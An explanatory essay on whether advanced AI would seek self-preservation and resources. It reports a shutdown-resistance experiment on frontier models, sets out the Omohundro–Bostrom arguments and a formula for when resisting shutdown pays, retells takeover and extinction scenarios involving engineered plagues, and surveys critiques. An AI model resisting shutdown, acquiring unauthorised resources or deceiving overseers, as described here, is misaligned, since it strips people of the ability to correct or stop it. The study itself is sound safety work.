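# Self-preservation and resource acquisition by advanced AI, and what they would mean for human work and survival

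## What is being asked and the terms needed

Self-preservation and resource acquisition are behaviours that some researchers expect of advanced AI systems almost regardless of what people build them to do, because a system that pursues a goal usually does better if it keeps running and has more to work with. If that holds, and if AI becomes far more capable than people, the interests of the two could conflict. Writers disagree widely about what would happen then. Some expect human extinction. Others expect people to live on under machines they no longer control, or to lose their jobs and little else, and some expect no conflict at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

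### The shutdown case

A recent experiment illustrates the shutdown problem on a small scale. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems. The models ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a notice told the model that the next fetch would run a script to shut it down. If it let the script run, it could not answer the remaining problems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models in the test (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) still answered later problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

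An *agent* is an AI system that acts with some independence, making plans, using tools and carrying on towards a goal in spite of obstacles. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is barely an agent, while a model working through a queue of maths problems on a computer it can operate is one. An agent's *final goal* is what it pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps to reach something else. If the model's final goal is to solve the maths problems, staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which matters only because the model can't solve anything while it is off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016) makes the same point about chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play while it is off.

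*Self-preservation* is action by an AI system to keep itself running or to keep its goals unchanged. The second half of that definition matters for software because, as Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will*, a program that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. If the maths agent could hand its remaining problems to an identical copy, the shutdown would not set back its goal. It would still have reason to protect the goal itself, since a successor with a different goal might leave the problems unsolved.

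The word "suppose" above marks an assumption, because nobody can simply read a final goal off a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a follow-up in the same test environment. The company's researchers examined the written reasoning of one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting. Explicit instructions did not always have that effect. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite being told not to. The Google DeepMind team contrasts its explanation with "self-preservation", by which it means an agenda of the model's own. On the broader definition, avoiding shutdown in order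 to finish the maths is still self-preservation, of the instrumental kind that most of the arguments are about.

*Resource acquisition* is gaining control of compute, money, energy, materials, machines or human labour beyond what the operators granted. *Compute* is the chips and running time used to train and operate AI systems. The maths agent had no evident need for extra resources. If the problems were too hard for its machine, though, more compute would raise its chances of solving them, and an agent that rented servers on someone else's account would be acquiring resources. Omohundro (2008) imagined a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Instrumental convergence* is the general claim that agents with very different final goals would share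 instrumental goals like these.

Self-preservation and resource acquisition do not require a machine to feel anything. People usually value their own survival for its own sake, but Bostrom warns against assuming that a program that avoids being shut off does too. He argues that a designer could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, and under a fairly wide range of conditions it would still have reason to survive as a means to its goals. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he notes that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet most people file one because failing to do so causes trouble that interferes with their other goals. Bengio and colleagues similarly define terms such as "deception" by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

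### What an AI system runs on

One script was enough to end a model's run in the experiment. An AI system's survival outside the experiment depends on a long chain of physical things, nearly all of which people maintain.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in a large file that anyone with access can copy to another machine, but the file does nothing until specialised chips run it. These are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed for computer graphics but which also suit the parallel arithmetic of AI. The most capable systems need many such chips at once, so companies house them in data centres, which need cooling, network connections, repair crews and a great deal of electricity. The electricity requires power stations and a grid, which need their own crews.

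Chips also wear out, and running more copies of a system eventually requires more chips. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, lists what AI systems would have to do for themselves if every human suddenly died. To get more chips, they would have to extract quartz pure enough for semiconductors from specialised mines, make it into silicon wafers in factories, and turn the wafers into chips with lithography machines. They would then have to put up giant buildings for the chips and build new power sources to run them. Today people do this work, using machines that other people build and repair.

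Some links would fail sooner than others. A data centre that loses power stops almost immediately, but one that has power and gets no new chips can run until its hardware fails. Cotra notes that better software could also make up for the lack of new chips for a time, by fitting more copies of a system onto the same chips. An AI system that tried to get rid of people would therefore need electrical work done long before it needed mining done, but it would eventually need people or robots to do both. Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI systems with the physical infrastructure to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.

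### Four outcomes

Public argument about AI tends to run together four outcomes that can occur separately.

*Loss of human work* means that machines do most of what people now do for pay, and that employment and wages fall far as a result. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. "Exposed" covers tasks that AI can assist with as well as tasks it can take over. Economists disagree about what will follow from this exposure, partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people can. Even if it does, people without jobs could in principle still own the machines, pass laws about them and turn them off.

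*Loss of human control* is harder to define because researchers disagree about how severe the loss must be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a fairly broad definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires that there be no clear way to regain control. A model that evades a shutdown script arguably meets the broad definition already, but it falls far short of the stricter ones because the researchers could end the run whenever they liked.

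People can also lose control in more than one way. In *active* loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. The extreme case is *takeover*, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. In *passive* loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems, because their competitors are doing so or because they trust the systems' judgement, until they can no longer take those decisions back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can also make people lose control without any AI gaining it. For instance, if AI agents wrecked a country's payment system, neither people nor the agents would control it afterwards.

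*Mass death* is the death of a large part of humanity, with some survivors. It could happen without any loss of control over AI. For example, a group could develop a biological weapon using an AI system that follows instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

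*Extinction* means that every human dies, whereas mass death leaves survivors. The difference has practical consequences for a hostile AI, because killing everyone would leave no technicians. Cotra observes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. Experts disagree about whether extinction is a realistic prospect. Bengio and colleagues describe one camp that finds it plausible and another that expects AI never to gain the necessary abilities, or expects monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

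The four outcomes don't necessarily lead to one another, and they don't form a fixed order of severity. Work could disappear while people keep full control. People could also be busier after a takeover than before it, since Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold power securely while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that permanent loss of control will not always mean extinction or catastrophe, though it probably means a poor future, anywhere from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

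"Existential risk" covers more than the risk of extinction. In Bostrom's definition, which Thorstad adopts, an existential catastrophe also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential. Eight billion people living indefinitely under machine rule could qualify, so an estimate of existential risk is not an estimate of the chance that everybody dies.

### Slow and fast takeoff

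*Takeoff* is the passage from AI roughly as capable as a human to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by how long they last. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out his division:

| Takeoff | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
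| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

Later writers use "fast" more loosely, to mean that AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within about a year. A six-month rise is fast in this sense but moderate in Bostrom's. Readers can assume the looser sense unless a writer's own limit is given.

Takeoff speed is measured from the arrival of human-level AI, so it is a separate question from when takeoff begins. A slow takeoff could begin next year, or a fast one in 2070. The speed affects how people can respond. If takeoff lasted decades, governments could write treaties, courts could settle who owns what, and workers could retrain or retire. If it lasted months, officials would have to improvise with existing institutions. If it lasted days, the only protections would be those engineers had already installed.

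Two feedback loops could drive a fast rise in what AI can do. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. In an *industrial explosion*, AI-run robots and factories build more robots and factories. The first could in principle run well ahead of the second, in which case highly capable software would still depend on people for physical work. Speed also affects who ends up with power, because a short head start is worth more when progress is accelerating. A lead large enough for one actor, human or machine, to dominate all the others is called a *decisive strategic advantage*.

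### Four questions and six views

The outcome depends mainly on the AI's goals, what resources it can obtain, how fast it improves, and whether it still needs people.

The maths agent can show how these questions interact. A far more capable successor that wanted its problems solved and gave no weight to human welfare would be a *misaligned AI*, one whose goals conflict seriously with what its developers intended. If it could obtain nothing beyond its own test machine, it would be a nuisance. If it could obtain money and servers but improved slowly, people would have time to notice and cut it off. If it improved too fast for that but still needed power-station crews, it would have a reason to keep them alive, though not to leave them in charge. That reason would disappear only if it needed nobody. Even then, much would depend on the first question, because an agent that cared about people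 a little might spare them if doing so took few resources. This reasoning doesn't apply to passive loss of control, in which people give up control voluntarily and the AI need not want anything from them.

Six views answer these questions differently.

1. A misaligned superintelligence would take control of everything it could use, and people would die as a result.
2. AI agents would not seek power by default, because having goals does not by itself push an agent strongly enough in that direction (the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to measure the push).
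3. AI systems would depend on human labour and human-run industry too heavily to destroy the people who supply them.
4. Trade with people would serve AI systems better than conflict, partly because of *comparative advantage*: even a party that is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to a partner who gives up less to do it.
5. AI systems could take over and still leave people alive.
6. People could lose their jobs, their influence and finally their say over the future without any takeover, as AI systems gradually replaced them in the economy and in government.

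## The view that a misaligned superintelligence would take everything and people would die

People who hold this view expect that a superintelligence whose goals leave people out would find a use for nearly everything people live on, and would have good reason to stop anyone from interfering. They don't expect it to hate anyone. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." The two work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, and in 2025 they made the case to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

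Most of the book's reasoning comes from Omohundro and Bostrom. Years before anyone had AI agents to test, they worked out what a capable goal-seeking system would have reason to do.

### Intelligence without kindness

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It is his answer to the common hope that a superintelligence would see that killing people is wrong. He imagines one that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them. An agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp those truths.

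The thesis only concerns what is possible, and an AI that cares about people is possible too. To argue that AI is dangerous, Bostrom adds that an AI that values only digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Yudkowsky adds that an AI need only be indifferent to one or more human values to be extremely dangerous. Bostrom made his claim in 2012, before there were language models that learn from enormous quantities of human writing, and it is easier to dispute now.

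### Survival, and when resisting shutdown pays

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in 2007 and published in 2008, defines a "drive" as a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. His standard example is a chess-playing robot.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, bases the drives on a theorem from economics. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. According to the theorem, others can exploit any agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them before anyone exploits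 them. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker who would exploit it, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being somewhat inconsistent and saves effort. The calculations in this literature may therefore describe real AI systems only roughly.

Omohundro argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that the robot could do much more to protect itself than guard its off switch. If it expects its engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it has reason to kill the engineer, because its goal concerns only chess and gives no weight to murder. It also has reason to toughen its body, back up its data, and spread copies of itself over distant places. Losing one copy would then matter less, but Omohundro thinks each would usually still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of another copy's.

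How far an agent would go depends on the stakes. Suppose it expects to gain a value V from finishing its task, and there is a probability p that someone will shut it down first. If it does nothing, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it can reliably block the shutdown at a cost c, it can expect V − c. Blocking is the better choice when V − c is greater than (1 − p)V, which simplifies to:

pV > c

Suppose the agent has 100 maths problems left, the chance of shutdown is 10%, and blocking it would take the time needed for 4 problems. Resisting saves 10 problems on average and loses 4, so the agent can expect to solve 6 more by resisting. The inequality would be the same if V were chess games, paperclips or, for a robot in a *Scientific American* article, a cup of coffee.

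The result depends on some assumptions, though. V has to lie in the future. A chatbot that has already given its one answer has nothing left to gain, so V is zero and resisting is never worth any cost. The agent must also have a real chance of success and give no weight to obedience. If resistance works only with probability s, and the agent counts defying its operators as a loss of d, the condition becomes:

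spV > c + d

With the figures above, a 30% chance of success and no weight on obedience, resisting saves 3 problems on average but loses 4, so the agent allows the shutdown. If d were 20, it would comply even if resistance were certain to work.

Building agents with a large d is a remedy only if d outweighs pV for every prize the agent might come across, and an agent that wants as much of something as possible may come across very large prizes. Greater ability also raises s and lowers c, so years of good conduct would not rule out later resistance, even if the agent's goals stayed the same. Bostrom warns that an agent that wants digits of pi might promote human welfare for as long as that was the best way to get them, but if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn."

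### Goals, abilities and resources

An agent has reason to protect its goal as well as itself, so Omohundro expects the chess robot to resist if engineers try to make it value checkers too. Bostrom and Omohundro both list exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it. It might discard part of its goal if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Omohundro adds cases of duress, such as a defeated military system that accepts altered goals to avoid being destroyed. In most of these exceptions, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the goal it already has. Such exceptions would not help people who discovered that they had given an AI the wrong goal, since the AI would have reason to prevent the correction they wanted to make.

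Better reasoning helps with most goals, and Omohundro points out that an agent uses resources once to become more efficient and then benefits for the rest of its life. He thinks trying to stop AI systems from improving themselves is hopeless, because a system that can't edit its own code could build another program to do the work or add a new layer on top of that code. Bostrom sees more reasons for an agent not to improve its reasoning. Thinking uses time and hardware, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need to be clever itself. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock to live on and then digests part of its own brain. But he thinks an agent with open-ended goals that could become the first superintelligence would value extra intelligence very highly, because coming first might let it shape everything that followed.

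Omohundro's chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has reason to hurry, because getting resources early lets it use them for longer and keep them from others. Even an AI with a modest goal could keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check would help less than the one before, but the AI would go on acquiring resources if doing so didn't set back anything else it valued.

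The argument for unlimited acquisition depends on resources being easy to obtain. Bostrom expects self-replicating space probes to make them so, because a single successful launch could start an expansion across much of the observable universe. An agent that lacks such technology, or that starts late among rivals of similar power, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more. The argument is therefore strongest for a single superintelligence with no serious competitor. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom says only that such an agent would "in many situations" have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. By 2014 he was arguing, in a passage that Gallow quotes, that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

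### How people would die

An AI could kill people because their deaths would help it, or as a side effect of doing something else.

A superintelligence might kill people to remove a threat. It might have little to fear from human armies, but Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might have different goals and enough power to compete with the first. The first could try to monitor everyone on Earth for signs of such a project, but he thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring clever opponents who were trying to avoid detection.

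Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to the post, is more worried about weaker AI systems and about AI systems that fight one another. An AI barely strong enough to attempt a takeover might threaten people and carry out its threats, or it might be unable to protect itself from them without killing them. In a war between AI systems, building up industry a few days faster could decide who won, and it might be that neither side would accept a delay to keep people alive. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

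People would die as a side effect if an AI used up or spoiled what they need. An AI that covered farmland with solar panels and factories would starve people without aiming to. Soares also argues that it could burn living things for energy. Citing a figure from memory that he hasn't rechecked, he says that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day, so burning all life on Earth would yield roughly ten days of sunlight, once. That is a small amount, but he argues that an indifferent AI would take it in addition to the sunlight, provided that extracting the energy took less energy than it yielded. If the AI then built a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of collectors around the sun, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched a living thing.

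Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is more plausible and more important than a Dyson sphere. Waste heat could cause such damage, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so today's waste heat has little effect on the planet's average temperature. If AI-run industry powered by nuclear fusion released 12,000 terawatts, Earth would have to radiate 10% more heat into space to stay in balance. Since the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, the planet's temperature as seen from space, now about 255 kelvin, would need to rise by about 2.4%, or roughly 6°C, before any feedbacks from ice or water vapour. If the industry started at today's energy use and doubled its output every year, it would reach 12,000 terawatts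 in a little over nine years, and the warming would reach nearly 50°C a little over three years later. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat than fusion plants, because the ground absorbs most of that sunlight anyway.

What might prevent the deaths depends on whether they are a means or a side effect. An AI that kills to remove a threat has reason to strike early, while people can still threaten it, but no such reason to kill people who can't. Deaths from land use or heat would come later, as industry grew, and an AI that cared slightly about people could avoid them with what Christiano considers a minuscule sacrifice. Soares compares humanity to horses after the car arrived. The number of horses fell sharply when people no longer needed them for work, and many of those that remain are kept because some people like having them around.

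### Two extinction stories

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about an AI named Sable. It copies itself out of its developer's control, but at first it depends on people to run the computers and factories it needs. It releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. People turn to AI for treatments and to do the work of the sick and dead, and they give it more computers and robots in the process. Once Sable can make its own machinery, it no longer needs the survivors, and they die as its industry spreads. Yudkowsky and Soares present the plot as one path among many, and they are much more confident about the ending than about the route. Bostrom similarly writes that we can predict that an agent would pursue its instrumental goals, but not the specific actions it would take.

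*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a scenario with specific dates and numbers, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people. It has two endings, and everyone dies in the "race" ending. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In January 2027 it is still paying billions of dollars for human workers to record themselves doing long tasks, which it uses as training data. By June it runs 250,000 copies of a system called Agent-3 to write and test code. Most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully, but research would still slow by half without any humans, because the best researchers have better judgement than Agent-3 about what to try next. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and its staff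 can barely follow the work.

Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it. Training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the company could check for honesty only in a fairly narrow set of cases. Kokotajlo and colleagues also suggest how an instrumental goal could turn into a final one. A model might begin by gathering resources to be a better assistant. Reasoning through that justification each time uses compute, so training gradually removes it, until the model pursues resources for their own sake. They call this best-guess speculation and note that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals such systems would have. If they are right, though, a system could seek power out of trained habit, without working out each time whether power would serve its other goals.

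In the scenario, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, which happens constantly in their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and extend its influence, much as human organisations do. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain already trusts it with more and more, including the design of its successor. In terms of the inequality above, escaping would mean giving up a position that was improving anyway. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, but a Chinese rival is two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 with the sole goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

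Up to this point the AI still needs people to build and run things in the physical world. Over the next two years it persuades them to help end that dependence. The US government uses its superintelligence to industrialise rapidly, especially by making robots, as officials already wanted to do. American and Chinese AI systems negotiate an apparent peace deal between their countries and create a joint successor, Consensus-1. A few niche human industries still trade with the robot economy, but it no longer needs most human workers.

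In the AI 2027 scenario, as the critical essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) retells it, the AI Consensus-1 spends about three months expanding around human settlements and covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining people too much of an impediment. It releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray once nearly everyone is infected, and drones hunt down the survivors. The killing is deliberate, but the motive has more to do with land than with any threat that people still pose. The critic objects that such a plague is far from certain to work, because the story gives AI's powers only to the attacker. People with comparable AI systems might detect or treat the disease in time.

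In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they don't know exactly when human-level AI will arrive. They explain that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They have also reconsidered the assumption that one American company would be far ahead of the others. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain goes into 2027 with two strong competitors only a month behind. Such rivals complicate Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion, but they don't necessarily make people safer, since Christiano's main worry is a war between AI systems.

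### Where the argument is open to attack

The argument that a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction depends on several premises all being true. One is that having goals pushes an agent strongly towards survival and power. Gallow finds some biases of this sort even in agents with randomly chosen desires, including a bias towards keeping those desires, but a bias can be too weak to produce a takeover. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) considers whether objective moral truths would undermine the theory, and whether its sharp distinction between final and instrumental goals applies to minds as messy as human ones. Another premise is that no one can reliably train an AI to put enough weight on obedience. If someone could, the AI would favour allowing shutdown over resisting it.

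Other critics accept that an advanced AI would have drives to preserve itself and acquire resources, but dispute how much it would gain by acting on them. They argue that it might depend on human workers for a long time, and that killing them during that time would destroy it too. They also argue that it might do better by trading with people than by taking what they have, though Soares replies that a capable enough AI could turn the atoms in people's bodies into a better trading partner.

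Soares and Christiano disagree most sharply about whether an AI would be indifferent to people. Soares confines his post to an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and he thinks that making one care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks AI systems will probably have messy preferences, as people do, and that there are many ways for a mind to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it. He also thinks that keeping people alive would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources, so he expects even a very weak preference for doing so to outweigh what the AI would gain by killing them. But an AI might instead slightly dislike having people around, and killing them would also take almost none of its resources.

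## The view that AI agents would not seek power by default

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that survival and resources would be useful to an AI with almost any goal. Critics mostly accept this but doubt that we can predict from it what an AI would do, since people don't pursue everything useful to them. Defenders have tried to state the argument mathematically, and many objections concern what the mathematics leaves out.

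### Counting goals at a fork

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which models an agent's world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

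They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can't control where it already is. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and it needn't involve authority over anyone.

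Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left switches it off for good. Going right takes it to a junction, where it can enter any one of three rooms and stay there forever. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The off state has a POWER of 1/2, its average reward. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, because the agent can pick the best of the three rooms, and the highest of three random rewards averages 3/4.

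Counting goals also gives 3/4. There are 24 ways to rank four end states from best to worst. The off state comes first in 6 of them and a room comes first in the other 18, so a patient agent goes right for three quarters of possible goals. With 99 rooms, it would go right for 99% of them. But a completely impatient agent (γ = 0) cares only about the next state, so it is as likely to go left as right.

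The argument also works without random rewards. If a goal ranks the off state first, swapping the off state's reward with that of one of the rooms produces a goal that favours going right. There are three rooms, so each goal that favours shutdown has three counterparts that don't. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, given some conditions on how the states connect. When the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. In their example, Pac-Man, the game ends if a ghost catches the player, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

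The result about shutdown is real, but it is narrower than people sometimes assume. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also give a small example in which the route with more power (3/4, against 2/3 for the alternative) is a detour, and is the best choice for only a third of goals. They warn that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power, because real agents rarely see their whole environment or behave optimally.

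*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents act optimally. A decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing some setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. One of the paper's examples is a procedure with a setting from 1 to 6, which picks A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. It isn't optimising anything, but five of the six settings lead to B. Similarly, most settings of a retargetable decision-maker lead to the larger set of outcomes, and an agent that stays on has more outcomes open to it. The result doesn't cover a procedure that picks A at every setting. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the idea to agents that learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and warns that highly retargetable training methods may eventually produce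 agents that seek power over people.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar went further in 2023, in work that Clark (2026) summarises in *The Veto Variable*. They considered all the goals that would fit an agent's training equally well, and argued that an agent that had learned one of them would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This narrows the set of goals considered, but it is still a theoretical argument rather than an experiment on a trained system.

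### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Thorstad thinks the theorems support the wrong claim. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: power would make many different goals more likely to succeed.
- *Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

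An argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the usual arguments establish something closer to Goal Realization. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The three claims differ in what they require of the previous section's condition for resisting shutdown, spV > c + d. Goal Realization requires only that spV be above zero. Goal Pursuit requires spV to exceed c + d, where d is the weight the agent gives to anything it would violate along the way. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires spV to exceed c + d even when d includes the weight the agent gives to the ruin of everyone else.

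Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that AI agents would try to overpower humanity, because avoiding shutdown is a long way from doing that. By their definition, an agent that wanted to save whales would seek power if it put itself in a better position to save them. Thorstad grants that an agent already bent on disempowering people would have reason to resist being turned off. But in that case the theorem explains only why the agent would be hard to stop, not why it wanted to disempower people in the first place.

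Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland had nine states, nine of the fork's twelve end states would be on the left, so three quarters of goals would favour going left. Defenders could accept this, but then they would also have an easy way to make most agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but it gives up the method that produced the original result, in which most goals favoured the rooms because there were more of them.

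Clark defends the argument without the counting, relying instead on the older point that shutting an agent down makes it less likely to achieve an unfinished goal. If the maths agent wants 100 more problems solved, every state in Dreamland is worth nothing to it, and adding more states wouldn't change that. This seems to be the part of the original argument that the Dreamland example doesn't refute, but it shows only that such agents have some reason to stay on. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

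### Why random desires don't favour survival

Gallow starts from assumptions that should suit those who expect AI agents to seek power by default. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He assigns each way the world might turn out a number for how much Sia wants it. Every number has the same expected value, is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and is independent of the others.

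When Sia faces a single choice between two actions, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. For any set of desires that makes the first action better, there is an equally likely mirror-image set, with every number flipped around the average, that makes the second better by the same margin. This holds even if one action keeps her running and the other destroys her.

Sia's random desires can be about her own actions, because Gallow describes the possible worlds in enough detail to include what she did. So although a dead agent can't get anything done, she might want to be destroyed. Or she might want to calculate digits of π and dislike stopping to turn people into something else. Gallow thinks that ruling out such desires in advance would be a form of the anthropomorphism that Bostrom warns against.

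Biases do appear once Sia has more than two options, or a series of choices. One bias favours actions that leave less to chance. If an action is certain to produce one world, its value to Sia is a single random draw. If it might produce any of four worlds with equal probability, its value is the average of four draws, which varies less. The certain action is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's probabilities of choosing each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%.

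Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she can expect to get whichever prize she currently likes better. So she compares the world where she changes her desires and gets *a* with the better of the two worlds where she keeps them and gets *a* or *b*. If the desirability of each world is drawn from the same random distribution, the world where she changes her desires is the best of the three only a third of the time, so she keeps her desires in two cases out of three.

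The remaining bias is towards actions that lead to more choices later, and it explains the result at the fork. Sia would usually go right there too, but she does so because that way leads to more rooms, and survival doesn't always bring more choices. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which guarantees her survival and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more decisions than stopping, so random desires make her much more likely to play, at least if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it.

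Gallow also points out that an action can become more likely and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be slightly more inclined to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do it.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the idea that AI agents would tend to preserve themselves. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he points out that a destroyed agent has only one prospect, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same prospect by doing nothing, and it has others as well. If survival requires no sacrifice, an agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose it.

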